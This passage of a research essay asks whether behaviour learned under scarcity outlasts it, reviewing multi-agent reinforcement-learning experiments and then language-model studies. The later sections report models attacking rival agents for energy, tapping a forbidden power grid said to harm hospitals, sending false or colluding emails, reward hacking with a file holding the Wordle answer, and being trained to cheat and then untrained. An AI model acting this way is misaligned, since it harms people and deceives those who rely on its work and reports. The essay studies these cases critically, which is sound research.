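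More training should correct such an error, since every useless tag takes time away from harvesting. But tagging kept becoming more common as training continued, which suggests that the agents benefited from it. This evidence is not decisive, because agents would correct the error slowly if each wasted tag lost them only a fraction of an apple, and their rivals were also changing.

An agent may also tag because its rivals do. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured the payoffs in a two-player version of the game. A player that stunned its rival and harvested alone earned about 0.9 points per step, while the rival lost about 0.01. In Gathering, two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each has some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets.

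But tagging can develop without retaliation. In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues let only one of twelve agents use the beam, so the others couldn't tag it back. That agent learned to keep the others out of a small territory, harvested there without exhausting the apples, and collected more than they did.

Retaliation could still keep a conflict going after the shortage that started it has ended. In the earlier example with plentiful apples, a player gives up 5 apples to attack but loses 12.5 if it is out of the game for 25 steps. Attacking first is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a 40% chance of preventing that loss. Two players that expect to be attacked could keep fighting even with enough apples for everyone, much like the boys at Robbers Cave after their contests ended.

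### Newer work on the same games

Later experiments show that agents do not always go through all three phases. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) reports a new version of the commons experiment using PPO, an algorithm that learns from recent experience instead of a large store of old experience. The agents learned to overharvest and kept doing so even with prolonged training.

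In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), apples came to last for the whole round while attacks fell almost to zero under most of the algorithms tested. In the 2017 experiment, by contrast, the supply recovered as peace declined. The beam may explain the difference. In the newer version it only moves a rival to a random place, so an attacker gets little time alone with the apples and T in the formula is small. The study also concerns algorithms that build fairness into what the agents learn to maximize.

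A group that seems to have settled down can also become violent without any change in the apple supply. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) doubled the training length for several kinds of agents in a version of the commons game. Most of the agents it proposes barely changed, but one kind collapsed into beam fights. An increase in attacks after a change in supply might therefore be due to the extra training.

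Two recent studies use language models in these games. In the first, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), models wrote programs to play Gathering and revised them three times. Ten copies of each program played together. When the models were given only the average reward, they wrote elaborate combat routines. When they were also given measures of equality, sustainability and peace, they wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked. The apple supply was the same in both cases, so scarcity alone did not determine whether the programs fought.

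The two kinds of feedback also led to almost the same harvest. With the model Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ten players together collected 4.58 apples per step after reward-only feedback and 4.59 after the fuller feedback. If a combat routine makes little difference to the harvest, reward-only feedback puts little pressure on a model to remove it. An inherited behavior that hardly affects survival can likewise persist.

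In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had language models play directly. Five copies of a model shared an orchard for five consecutive trials of up to 400 steps each. Each copy kept the notes it had written after the previous trial, but every trial began with apples on all the trees, even if the previous one had ended in shortage.

None of the eight models made the orchard last for a full trial. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest because its copies waited for apples to grow back. Its orchard lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all the copies concluded that waiting was not worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

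The agents still held this conclusion when the orchard was full, but not only because of the last shortage. Apples regrew by the same rules, and each copy still faced rivals that took what it left. Those rivals were copies of the same model reaching the same conclusion, so their distrust was partly self-fulfilling. The researchers could read the reason in the agents' notes, which is harder to do with a Q-network.

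### Melting Pot's aggressive agents

Some agents have remained aggressive after being separated from the agents they learned to attack among. These agents come from Melting Pot, a set of games that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. The games test how well trained agents deal with unfamiliar ones, and no agent learns during a test.

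In one of the games, Territory: Rooms, nine players earn points by claiming parts of a map, and can also destroy territory permanently. The designers wanted some of the strangers to be aggressive, so they trained a group of agents alongside companions that got a bonus for being extremely destructive. The agents in the group got no bonus for attacking, but they became fairly aggressive too, although they still focused mainly on claiming territory.

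Agents that had trained only with each other, using a standard algorithm called A3C, earned an average of 236 points in their own group. When one of them joined eight of the aggressive agents, it earned 27. An agent that had trained directly against the aggressive group earned 273, so an agent could still score well among aggressive neighbors, but only if it had learned how to deal with them.

Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) made similar agents for the commons game in *Melting Pot 2.0*. These agents earned points only for apples, but they trained beside agents that got a bonus for attacking, and they became quick to attack any agent nearby. In the test, two of them join five unfamiliar agents, and the agents that got the bonus are absent.

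This is weak evidence for the dispositional reading. The agents could not learn that their new neighbors were less dangerous, because the designers had switched learning off. Attacking a rival may also still have left them more apples. To measure the effect of training among hostile agents, we would need to know how often agents trained among ordinary ones attack the same strangers. The designers also rejected some candidates for their tests that did not behave as intended, which may have excluded milder agents.

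Other agents in Melting Pot provide clearer examples of behavior that outlasts its incentive:

- Some agents lost points for attacking during training. They never attack in the tests, where attacking has no penalty.
- Others lost points for crossing the middle of a room. They still keep to their own side when crossing is free.
- In a team game called King of the Hill, some agents earned points in training only for shooting opponents while their own team held the hill. In the tests, only holding the hill earns points, but some of these agents still wait at the other team's starting point to shoot players as they appear.

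Peaceful behavior persisted as well as aggression did, as one would expect when policies are frozen, so aggression itself doesn't seem to cause the persistence. Testing agents that keep learning would be more informative, because they might abandon behavior that no longer earns reward.

### The missing switch from scarce to plentiful apples

Apparently nobody has published an experiment measuring how often agents that learned to attack over scarce apples still attack once apples become plentiful. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* changes the rewards in a version of the commons game, but not the supply of apples.

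The original Gathering study came closest to testing whether the behavior persists. To estimate the value of each way of playing, Leibo and colleagues had players trained under scarcity play against players trained under plenty at every level of supply they tested, so some players from the scarce condition played with plentiful apples. But the researchers recorded only how many apples each player collected. A low score could mean that a player wasted time on attacks or was poor at harvesting a rich map.

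Even a record of their attacks would have been hard to interpret, because a player trained only with scarce apples had never seen a map full of them. Its behavior there would depend on how its network happened to generalize. Agents in the commons game see both conditions, since every round begins with plenty, so they can learn to attack only when apples run low.

If the players kept learning after the switch to plenty, their stored experience would delay the change in their behavior. A Gathering player normally learned from its latest 100,000 steps, so for about the first 100 rounds of plenty it would still be training partly on experience of scarcity.

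Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds several of these games, including the commons game, to train agents at least 50 times faster than Melting Pot's standard software. For the commons game, it measures only the number of apples left on the map, so an experimenter would also have to count the attacks.

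## Agents whose goal or game changes after training

Nobody seems to have switched learning agents from scarce apples to plentiful ones, but researchers have changed what agents earn rewards for. Brown and Young (2026, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*) trained agents to find one object in a maze, then trained copies of those agents to find another. The agents had no rivals and nothing was scarce, so the experiment isolates the effect of changing the goal.

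### One object, then another

Each maze was an 8 by 8 grid with randomly placed walls. Reaching the object earned 1 point and ended the round, while every other move lost 0.1 points. The objects were red, blue or black, and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring, for 12 combinations. Brown and Young trained one agent on each combination for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red and black objects. The main analysis used these 96 copies and the 12 original agents, 108 in total.

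In the tests, each maze held two objects and the agent could go to either. Brown and Young added a new color and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs. Every agent went through 100 mazes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

They summarized each agent's choices with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Every object gets a rating, and the ratings of two objects give the chance that the agent picks A over B:

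chance of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

So an agent should pick an object rated 200 points above another about 76% of the time. Ratings fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object it would prefer in the remaining pairs with 89.7% accuracy, excluding near ties. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though the training in this analysis had never offered them a choice. To measure how much an agent valued red, for example, Brown and Young averaged its ratings of all red objects.

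An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, so its preferences did not depend only on its latest training. Across the two-stage agents, features that had appeared only in the first goal also had much higher ratings than in agents whose training was the same except for that feature.

Brown and Young found that when the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red strongly, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Order also mattered in these cases, since agents often valued the cross shape much less if it belonged to the later goal. When the goals shared no features, they found no strong effect of order.

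### How old values limit new ones

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million connections with ten numbers that determine how much the agent values each color and shape. An object's value is the sum of the values of its color and its shape. Training raises the value of the goal to a target level, then stops changing it.

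In a simplified version, all features start at zero, the target is 1, and color and shape contribute equally to learning. Each of the goal's two features then rises by

½ × (1 − present value of the goal)

An agent that trains on a red diamond ends with a value of 0.5 each for red and diamond. When it moves on to a red cross, the object is already worth 0.5 because it is red. The agent has only 0.5 left to learn, split equally between red and cross, so red rises to 0.75 and cross reaches 0.25. The table shows the outcome for this agent and three others.

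| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This one rule produces persistence, strengthening and the effect of order. It closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model of animal learning, in which an animal learns little about a new signal if a familiar one already predicts the reward.

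The full model also allows some features to influence learning more than others. Shapes generally had more influence than colors. The cross had the most influence, and black, which was also the color of the walls, had the least. What an agent retains from early training may therefore depend on both what earned the reward and which features its network learns most easily.

To estimate how much the earlier training mattered, Brown and Young fitted versions of the model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a worthless second object in the maze. The full model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage of training and 87.1% for one that used every stage but ignored their order. Order therefore made little difference on average, but leaving out earlier training made predictions considerably worse.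 When the comparison excludes how often agents reached neither object, the gap between the full model and the last-stage version narrows to 79.0% against 71.7%.

These figures include agents trained in only one stage, which had no earlier goal. Brown and Young also fitted the model to single-stage agents alone and used it to predict the preferences of two-stage agents. Its prediction error was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the version that used only the last stage and 0.378 for random guessing. The last goal alone accounted for about 59% of the full model's improvement over guessing.

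The agent's lasting preference for blue diamonds isn't good evidence for the dispositional reading, because the second-stage mazes contained none. Like an agent that never tries grabbing again, it could not learn that blue diamonds had stopped earning points. If the old goal instead remains in the maze as a worthless distraction, the model predicts that training will lower the value the agent assigns to it, but more and more slowly as the agent goes to it less often.

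The experiment is only a loose guide to behavior learned under scarcity, because Brown and Young studied preferences for objects, used one learning algorithm and one type of network, and trained each agent from one random start. They acknowledge that much longer training might weaken the influence of earlier goals.

### When a network learns more slowly

A network may also keep an old behavior because it has become worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. According to *AltNet* (2025), its precise cause is unknown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes changes that can accompany it, including artificial neurons that stop responding and connections that grow too strong. The survey cites an experiment by Nikishin and colleagues in which 100 steps of excessive early training impaired an agent's performance for hundreds of thousands of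 steps. In work by Dohare and colleagues, standard networks trained on one task after another lost all plasticity within a few million updates.

In the value-update rule, loss of plasticity amounts to a fall in the learning rate α. If α dropped from 0.1 to 0.001 during a long shortage, the agent would need 2,302 unrewarded tries, rather than 22, for the value of grabbing to fall from 1 to below 0.1. It would be just as slow to give up any other behavior, so its persistence would not show a particular attachment to grabbing. An experimenter could test for lost plasticity by comparing how quickly this agent and a new one learn something unrelated to food.

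Brown and Young consider their results consistent with loss of plasticity, a decline in the ability to learn, but this decline probably wasn't the main cause. Their agents often did worse when the goal changed, then recovered quickly. The model also reproduces the persistence without any such decline.

The timing of a shortage could matter more if plasticity does decline. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) found that the loss was most pronounced early in training. Random disturbances to agents' observations and actions sped up the loss in harder tasks, but could help preserve plasticity in easier ones. Shortages are often unpredictable too, but the paper did not test unpredictable rewards.

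In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's own randomness can also affect how much plasticity it loses when trained with PPO, the algorithm that Brown and Young used. They studied agents that choose from a continuous range of movements, so the result may not apply to a maze with four possible moves.

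*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that most research on plasticity loss switches tasks abruptly, and reports that gradual change reduces the loss. An experiment that ended a shortage suddenly might therefore find more persistence than one in which food slowly became plentiful.

### Fighting without a disposition to fight

With more than one agent, behavior can outlast a shortage even if every agent learns quickly and has accurate information. Suppose agents meet in pairs, and each decides whether to share food or fight over it. The table gives an agent's payoff in each situation.

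| Situation | Scarcity | Plenty |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing with a sharer | 2 | 4 |
| Fighting a fighter | 1 | 2 |
| Fighting a sharer | 3 | 3 |
| Sharing with a fighter | 0 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that the other agent shares. Under scarcity, the average payoffs are

sharing = 2q

fighting = 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Fighting always pays 1 more, whatever the other agent does. Under plenty, the payoffs become

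sharing = 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q

fighting = 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Sharing now yields a higher reward than fighting only if q is above one half. Everyone sharing and everyone fighting are both stable, because no agent gains by being the only one to switch.

Agents trained under scarcity have all learned to fight. Suppose they still choose at random one time in ten, so that about 5% of their choices are to share. Under plenty, an agent then earns 1.15 on average when it shares and 2.05 when it fights, so it correctly learns from its occasional sharing to keep fighting.

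Unlike Balleine's sated rats or Solomon's jumping dogs, these agents have up-to-date information about both options. Their payoff from fighting has also doubled, from 1 to 2, although they would get 4 if they all shared.

If 60% of the agents had been sharing when plenty began, sharing would have earned 2.8 and fighting 2.6, so sharing would have spread. Two populations under identical conditions could therefore behave in opposite ways because of their pasts. This hysteresis in the population doesn't require any individual to have a disposition to fight. A fighter that moved to a population of sharers would earn 3 by fighting and 4 by sharing, and would learn to share. Agents that kept attacking in Gathering or the commons game after apples became plentiful could likewise be fighting only because the agents around them fight.

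### Cooperation learned under other rewards

Agents may also fail to cooperate under plenty even if they have never experienced scarcity. The plenty game is a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a riskier version. Each hunter earned 4 if both went for the stag and 1 if both went for hares. If only one went for the stag, that hunter lost at least 5 and the other earned 3.

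The agents started with random tendencies and rarely learned to hunt the stag. With a loss of 5, hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner does so more than 86% of the time, and few pairs start out that cooperative. A theorem in the paper implies that at most 27% of random starts lead to cooperation in this case. To show that past scarcity keeps agents fighting, an experimenter would therefore have to compare them with agents that had never faced scarcity.

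Tang and colleagues also changed agents' rewards, restored them and let the agents keep learning. They used a version of Agar.io, a game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller cells. Two players can corner prey together, but the larger one can then eat its partner. Agents trained from the start with a reward for eating their partner did not learn to hunt together. Other agents, trained with that reward removed, learned to cooperate about 1.6 times per round. After the researchers restored the reward and continued training, they cooperated about 2.0 times per round.

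The agents kept cooperating after the return of an incentive that had prevented other agents from learning to cooperate. They also ate each other more often than before, but mostly in exchanges where each let the other eat part of it in turn. They now averaged 8.9 points, compared with 3.3 for agents that had never experienced the altered rewards, so they had good reason to keep cooperating. But Tang and colleagues had tried several altered rewards and continued only with the most successful agents, so their result shows that cooperation can survive such a change, but not how often it does.

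### Raising exploration and restoring it

A temporary disturbance can move learning agents from one stable pattern to another. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) gives an example with two players that follow a mathematical version of Q-learning. Each chooses A or B, and both earn nothing unless their choices match. If both choose A, player 1 earns 10 and player 2 earns 2, and if both choose B, they earn 5 and 4 respectively.

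The players explore, meaning that they sometimes choose the option that seems worse. If player 2 chooses A with probability y, player 1 settles on choosing it with probability

x = 1 / (1 + e^(−(10y − 5(1 − y))/T))

where T is player 1's level of exploration. When T is close to zero, player 1 almost always takes the better option, and when T is very large, it practically flips a coin. A similar formula applies to player 2.

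At the start, the exploration parameter T is 1, and the players choose A only 5% and 14% of the time. Yang and colleagues then raise player 1's exploration and leave player 2's unchanged. Player 1 picks A more often by chance, which makes A more attractive to player 2. Once player 2 chooses A more than a third of the time, A becomes the better option for player 1 as well, and the original pattern breaks down. When T returns to 1, player 1 chooses A about 99.7% of the time.

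The payoffs and the levels of exploration are the same as at the start, but the players' behavior is completely different. Each still responds to what the other does, so this hysteresis doesn't require a disposition in either player. However, the example varies exploration while resources and payoffs stay the same, so it shows how a past disturbance can have lasting effects, but not that scarcity can.

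The new pattern raises player 1's average payoff from about 4.2 to 7.3 but lowers player 2's from about 3.3 to 1.5. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) proved that, depending on the game, a period of exploration can multiply or divide every agent's eventual payoff by an arbitrarily large factor.

*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to a large population stuck with a wasteful technology because each member benefits from using what the others use. As exploration rises past a critical level, the share using that technology drops abruptly from 69% to 15%. The share falls to zero after exploration returns to its original level.

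They also show that reducing all payoffs by the same proportion has the same effect as raising exploration, because it makes the differences between options matter less. This suggests that if food became so abundant that an agent had little to gain or lose by fighting, the agent might choose almost at random for a while.

If agents in the sharing game chose at random, half of them would share. At that point the two options would have equal expected payoffs, so chance would decide what happened next. If the payoff for mutual sharing were 5 instead of 4, sharing would be worthwhile once a third of the agents shared, so a period of random behavior would be enough to end the fighting.

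### Changing the payoffs themselves

Simulations in which the payoffs change come closer to a change in resources. In *Cooperation in changing environments* (2013), simulated populations played the prisoner's dilemma on networks while the researchers slowly varied the temptation to defect. Cooperation could depend on past as well as present temptation, but whether it did depended heavily on how far the temptation varied. *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014) also found this dependence on the past, called hysteresis, in a public goods game with punishment, as the return on contributions slowly rose and then fell. In both cases, strategies spread through the population according to their success, so the results may not apply to agents that learn from their own rewards.

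People can show the same effect. In an experiment by Romero (2011), groups played a game in which high effort paid off only if others made it too. When the cost of effort was 0.5, groups chose high effort 85% of the time if the cost had risen to that level, but only 13% of the time if it had fallen to it. Cutting the cost and then restoring it raised that 13% to 69%.

But people often escape a bad pattern when the game changes. In *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, Duffy and Fehr (2017) had groups of ten play repeatedly in random, anonymous pairs. Some groups started with a game whose payoffs were exactly ten times those of the scarcity game above, then switched to one in which, as in the plenty game, cooperation paid only if the other player cooperated more than half the time. Defection mostly did not carry over, although a few groups kept defecting. Players cooperated more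 in the game where cooperation could pay, whichever game they had played before.

The players' expectations of one another changed along with the payoffs. Duffy and Fehr had shown every player both payoff tables, so each could see that the game had changed and knew that the others could too. That may have convinced many of them that more than half the others would cooperate. The agents in the sharing example, by contrast, learn only from their own encounters, and almost every agent they meet still fights.

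## Language models under shortage and after rewarded misbehavior

The fighters in the sharing game could find out that food had become plentiful only by meeting one another and seeing what they earned, but a language model can be given that information in text. Developers train such a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text, and they usually keep the weights fixed while people use it. During use, the model's behavior also depends on its context, the text it works from, which includes its instructions, a description of the current situation and often a record of earlier events.

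A shortage can therefore affect a model's behavior through a description of the current situation, a record of an earlier shortage, or weights changed by training under shortage. The effect of the description should disappear as soon as the description changes. The effect of the record can outlast the shortage, but deleting the record removes it. Only changed weights can carry a behavior into a new session with no mention of the past.

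### Simulated shortages

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 put language models in simulated worlds where they could run out of energy, food or stock. None of these studies changed the models' weights, so they show how trained models respond to shortage but not what models would learn from it.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) reports the highest rate of attacks. It tested eight models by putting two agents side by side on a grid without food. Each agent started with 20 units of energy, used 1 to stay put or 2 to move, and died when it ran out. An agent could share energy with the other, or kill it and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but set no goal. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in half.

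Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but only GPT-4o attacked in more than 80% of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and three smaller models never attacked. When the prompt added that GPT-4o was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell to 17%. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

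A simple drive to survive doesn't explain the attacks, either. In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that, according to the prompt, would soon kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had killed for energy in half of the earlier trials, entered the poison every time. GPT-4.1 mini, which had never attacked, stayed out of the poison in two thirds of its trials.

The two-agent test had no version with food, so it can't show that shortage caused the attacks. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) varied the supply in *Survival at Any Cost?*. Four copies of a model each used 1 unit of power per turn and had to stay above zero for 13 turns. They could draw on a small shared battery or tap a city grid for 10 units at a time. The prompt said that tapping the grid was forbidden and directly harmed humans by taking power from hospitals and homes.

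In the scarce version, each copy started with 10 units, and all four could survive if they split the battery's 10 units equally. Copies in the other two versions started with 15 or 30 units, enough to survive without extra power. The table shows, for seven of the eleven models, how many times the four copies together tapped the grid in an average run.

| Model | Start with 30 units | Start with 15 units | Start with 10 units |
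|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Scarcity significantly changed the behavior of five of the eleven models, but the choice of model mattered more. In the formula from the section on selection, behavior = a + b × shortage, a is about 25 and b is about 11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while both are close to zero for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first three models in the table tapped the grid 63% to 78% as often with 30 units as with 10, so most of their harmful behavior did not depend on a real shortage.

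The behavior may still have depended on a mistaken belief that there was a shortage. On the fifth turn of one run, a copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote, "My power is at 16, which is dangerously low," although 16 units would have lasted until the end. The prompt also gave every copy the primary goal of surviving by maintaining its power. A model that overestimates how much it needs may act as it would in a shortage even when it has plenty, much like an animal that has not yet learned that food is available.

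*TerraLingua* (2026) reports more group aggression when food was abundant than in any condition where it was scarce. Its agents lived on a grid for up to 100 steps and could send messages, leave written notes and steal energy from each other. Another language model read the logs and counted aggressive episodes. The normalized count for groups was 0.33 with abundant food. For individual agents, however, the highest count was 0.12, in a scarce world where agents could not read one another's notes, compared with 0.093 under abundance.

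Agents in the abundant world could also look back over 20 steps, while those in the main scarce world saw only the current one. The longer memory cannot explain the whole difference, because agents with a 20-step memory and scarce food formed less aggressive groups. But abundant food was spread evenly over the map, while scarce food lay in clusters. The agents with abundant food also interacted often, so they may have had more opportunities to steal, as the crowded fruit flies met more rivals.

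In *The Energy Society* (2026), by Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, five small models used energy for every piece of text they generated and earned it by answering exam questions. Halving the number of questions from 12 to 6 per round had mixed effects. When each agent's goal was to maximize its own energy, the three smallest models still lasted all 30 rounds. Agents chose the same question more often, 17.2 times per run instead of 12.8, and then had to split the reward. No agent donated energy with either 12 or 6 questions per round.

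In a separate experiment with 12 questions, an agent could spend 10 units of energy to make a question worthless to everyone. Only one model did so, four times. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of restraint, because sabotage gained an agent no energy. By contrast, about a third of the Namibian herders paid to destroy another player's money even though they gained nothing from it.

Shortage may also lead to dishonesty. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. A language model judge labeled 12.6% of the emails misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. The odds of such an email were 1.58 times as high when the sender's stock was in its lowest quarter (95%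 confidence interval 1.09 to 2.29). If 12% of a sender's emails were misaligned at other times, about 18% would be misaligned when its stock was low.

The estimate fell to 1.36 and 1.31 when two other models labeled the emails, and to 1.10 when an email counted only if all three judges agreed. All three results are consistent with low stock having no effect. Falling revenue, another form of pressure, had no detectable effect even with the first judge's labels. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, some of which may have been mistakes. A model that is busy restocking may check its facts less, so the extra false claims may not have been attempts to get supplies.

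Of these simulations, the vending businesses come closest to showing what happens after a shortage, because stocks fall and recover within a single run. When Li and colleagues compared each sender only with itself, the odds of a misaligned email were still 1.51 times as high when the sender's stock was low as when it was high. But the high-stock emails include some sent before a shortage and some sent after it, so this analysis could miss a shortage making senders somewhat more dishonest for good.

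### Cheating that repeats within a session

Games with a planted way to cheat show more clearly how the record affects a model. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave models text games and a set of files, some of which offered an unfair advantage. In the word-guessing game Wordle, for example, one file contained the secret word. Using that file is reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a flaw in how a task is set up or scored instead of doing the task.

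Most models cheated more as the games got harder, which in Wordle meant having fewer guesses. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect by comparison, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under such threats. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not end it.

Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with the earlier games still in the context. Each model did this 20 times. The models often played several honest games first, but once a model had cheated, it was almost certain to cheat again. The researchers call hacking "addictive". Two other models never cheated in this version of the game.

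Part of this pattern would arise even if cheating in one game had no effect on the next. Suppose that half of all runs have a 90% chance of cheating in each game and the other half have a 10% chance. The overall rate is 50%, but a run that has just cheated is probably one of the first kind, so its chance of cheating in the next game is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

Finding the file explains why a run would begin with several honest games and then change, which fixed differences between runs don't explain. From then on, the model can look up the answer, and doing so continues to work. The incentive to cheat never disappeared in this experiment, so repeated cheating is expected under the instrumental reading, and the comparison with addiction goes beyond the evidence.

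The model's weights were also the same before and after the first cheat. Only the record changed, so a copy of the model without that record would presumably start by playing honestly again. What a rat has learned about a lever can't be erased so easily.

A record of misbehavior doesn't always lead to more of it. Mohammadi and Yavari tested two of the models that tapped the forbidden grid most often. After each tap, the simulation added a first-person sentence to the prompt for the next few turns, expressing strong guilt and an impulse to rectify the mistake. In the scarce version, this reduced taps per run from 36.0 to 8.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 31.3 to 8.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

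A fuller version of the system also described satisfaction after an agent had shared power. With both kinds of sentence, the two models tapped 8.2 and 6.9 times. When the simulation kept a lasting entry about each tap and the guilt that followed, they tapped 5.7 and 3.9 times. These results show that a model's past can lead it to tap more or less often, depending on how the record describes that past, even when the benefit of tapping stays the same. They don't show that the models felt guilty, since the researchers wrote the sentences.

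In the vending businesses, an earlier misaligned email from the same sender multiplied the odds of another by 1.64, and an earlier one from the other party multiplied them by 1.63. The odds of a misaligned email still fell by about 10% every 30 days over the simulated year, even though each business had a growing history of misleading emails. The decline also appeared within individual senders, so bankruptcies among dishonest businesses do not fully explain it.

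Seeing past results can also make agents more cautious. When Hansen and colleagues removed all history from the prompts, competing agents chose the hardest questions 57% of the time, compared with 38% when they could see past results. The researchers suggest that agents without this history may keep choosing hard questions because they cannot adjust to earlier failures.

A written record can also outlast the agents that produced it. In one run of *TerraLingua*, an agent wrote a note ordering all agents to report to a particular place and threatening any that did not. Other agents answered with manifestos for freedom, but another note still demanded obedience 187 steps later. That is nearly twice as long as any agent could live, so the agents knew of the earlier dispute only from what they read or heard from others. As in the peaceful baboon troop, a pattern persisted in the group after its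 first members were gone. However, notes did not generally make agents more hostile, since individual aggression was highest where agents could not read them.

### Training a model to cheat and then to stop

Apparently nobody has trained a language model under shortage and then tested it under plenty, so the evidence on behaviors trained into a model's weights comes from cheating and other misbehavior. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent for cheating in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained two models to cheat, trained the cheating out and checked whether it came back.

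Researchers used multiple-choice exam questions, most with an added hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed the answer. The models learned from 2,000 worked examples in which the answer followed the hint whenever there was one. The researchers measured how often a hint made a model switch to the wrong answer on questions it could otherwise answer correctly. This rate rose from 26% to 70% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 20% to 72% in the smaller Qwen3-4B.

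He and colleagues then tried six ways of removing the behavior:

- Fine-tuning on honest answers had the model imitate correct solutions to questions with hints.
- Gradient ascent adjusted the weights to make the cheating examples less likely.
- Prefix fine-tuning started with part of a cheating answer and taught the model to correct it.
- GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, had the model write four answers to each question, rewarding the right answer with 1 point and taking away 1 point for the hinted one.
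- A variant of GRPO began with a short round of fine-tuning on honest answers.
- PEARL, the researchers' own method, extended GRPO by also making the model continue from partway through old cheating answers.

The table shows the results immediately after this training. "Cheats" is how often the model switched to the hinted answer, and "right" is the share of all questions with hints that it answered correctly.

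| Training | GPT-OSS-20B cheats | GPT-OSS-20B right | Qwen3-4B cheats | Qwen3-4B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 42.9% |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3% | 14.0% | 71.9% | 9.7% |
| Then fine-tuning | 5.9% | 51.1% | 3.9% | 45.6% |
| Then gradient ascent | 44.7% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Then prefix fine-tuning | 8.4% | 48.5% | 4.7% | 44.8% |
| Then GRPO | 6.6% | 50.8% | 74.8% | 1.3% |
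| Then fine-tuning and GRPO | 7.2% | 48.6% | 1.3% | 41.6% |
| Then PEARL | 2.0% | 55.4% | 1.6% | 48.1% |

Most methods left the models cheating less than they had before being trained to cheat. After gradient ascent, Qwen3-4B followed the hint only 0.6% of the time, the lowest rate in the table, but this figure is misleading because the training had damaged the model's ability to answer questions with hints at all. It answered only 0.7% of them correctly.

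GRPO on its own failed completely with Qwen3-4B, possibly because the method learns only from differences between the four answers. It scores each one by

advantage = (reward − average reward of the four) / standard deviation of the four

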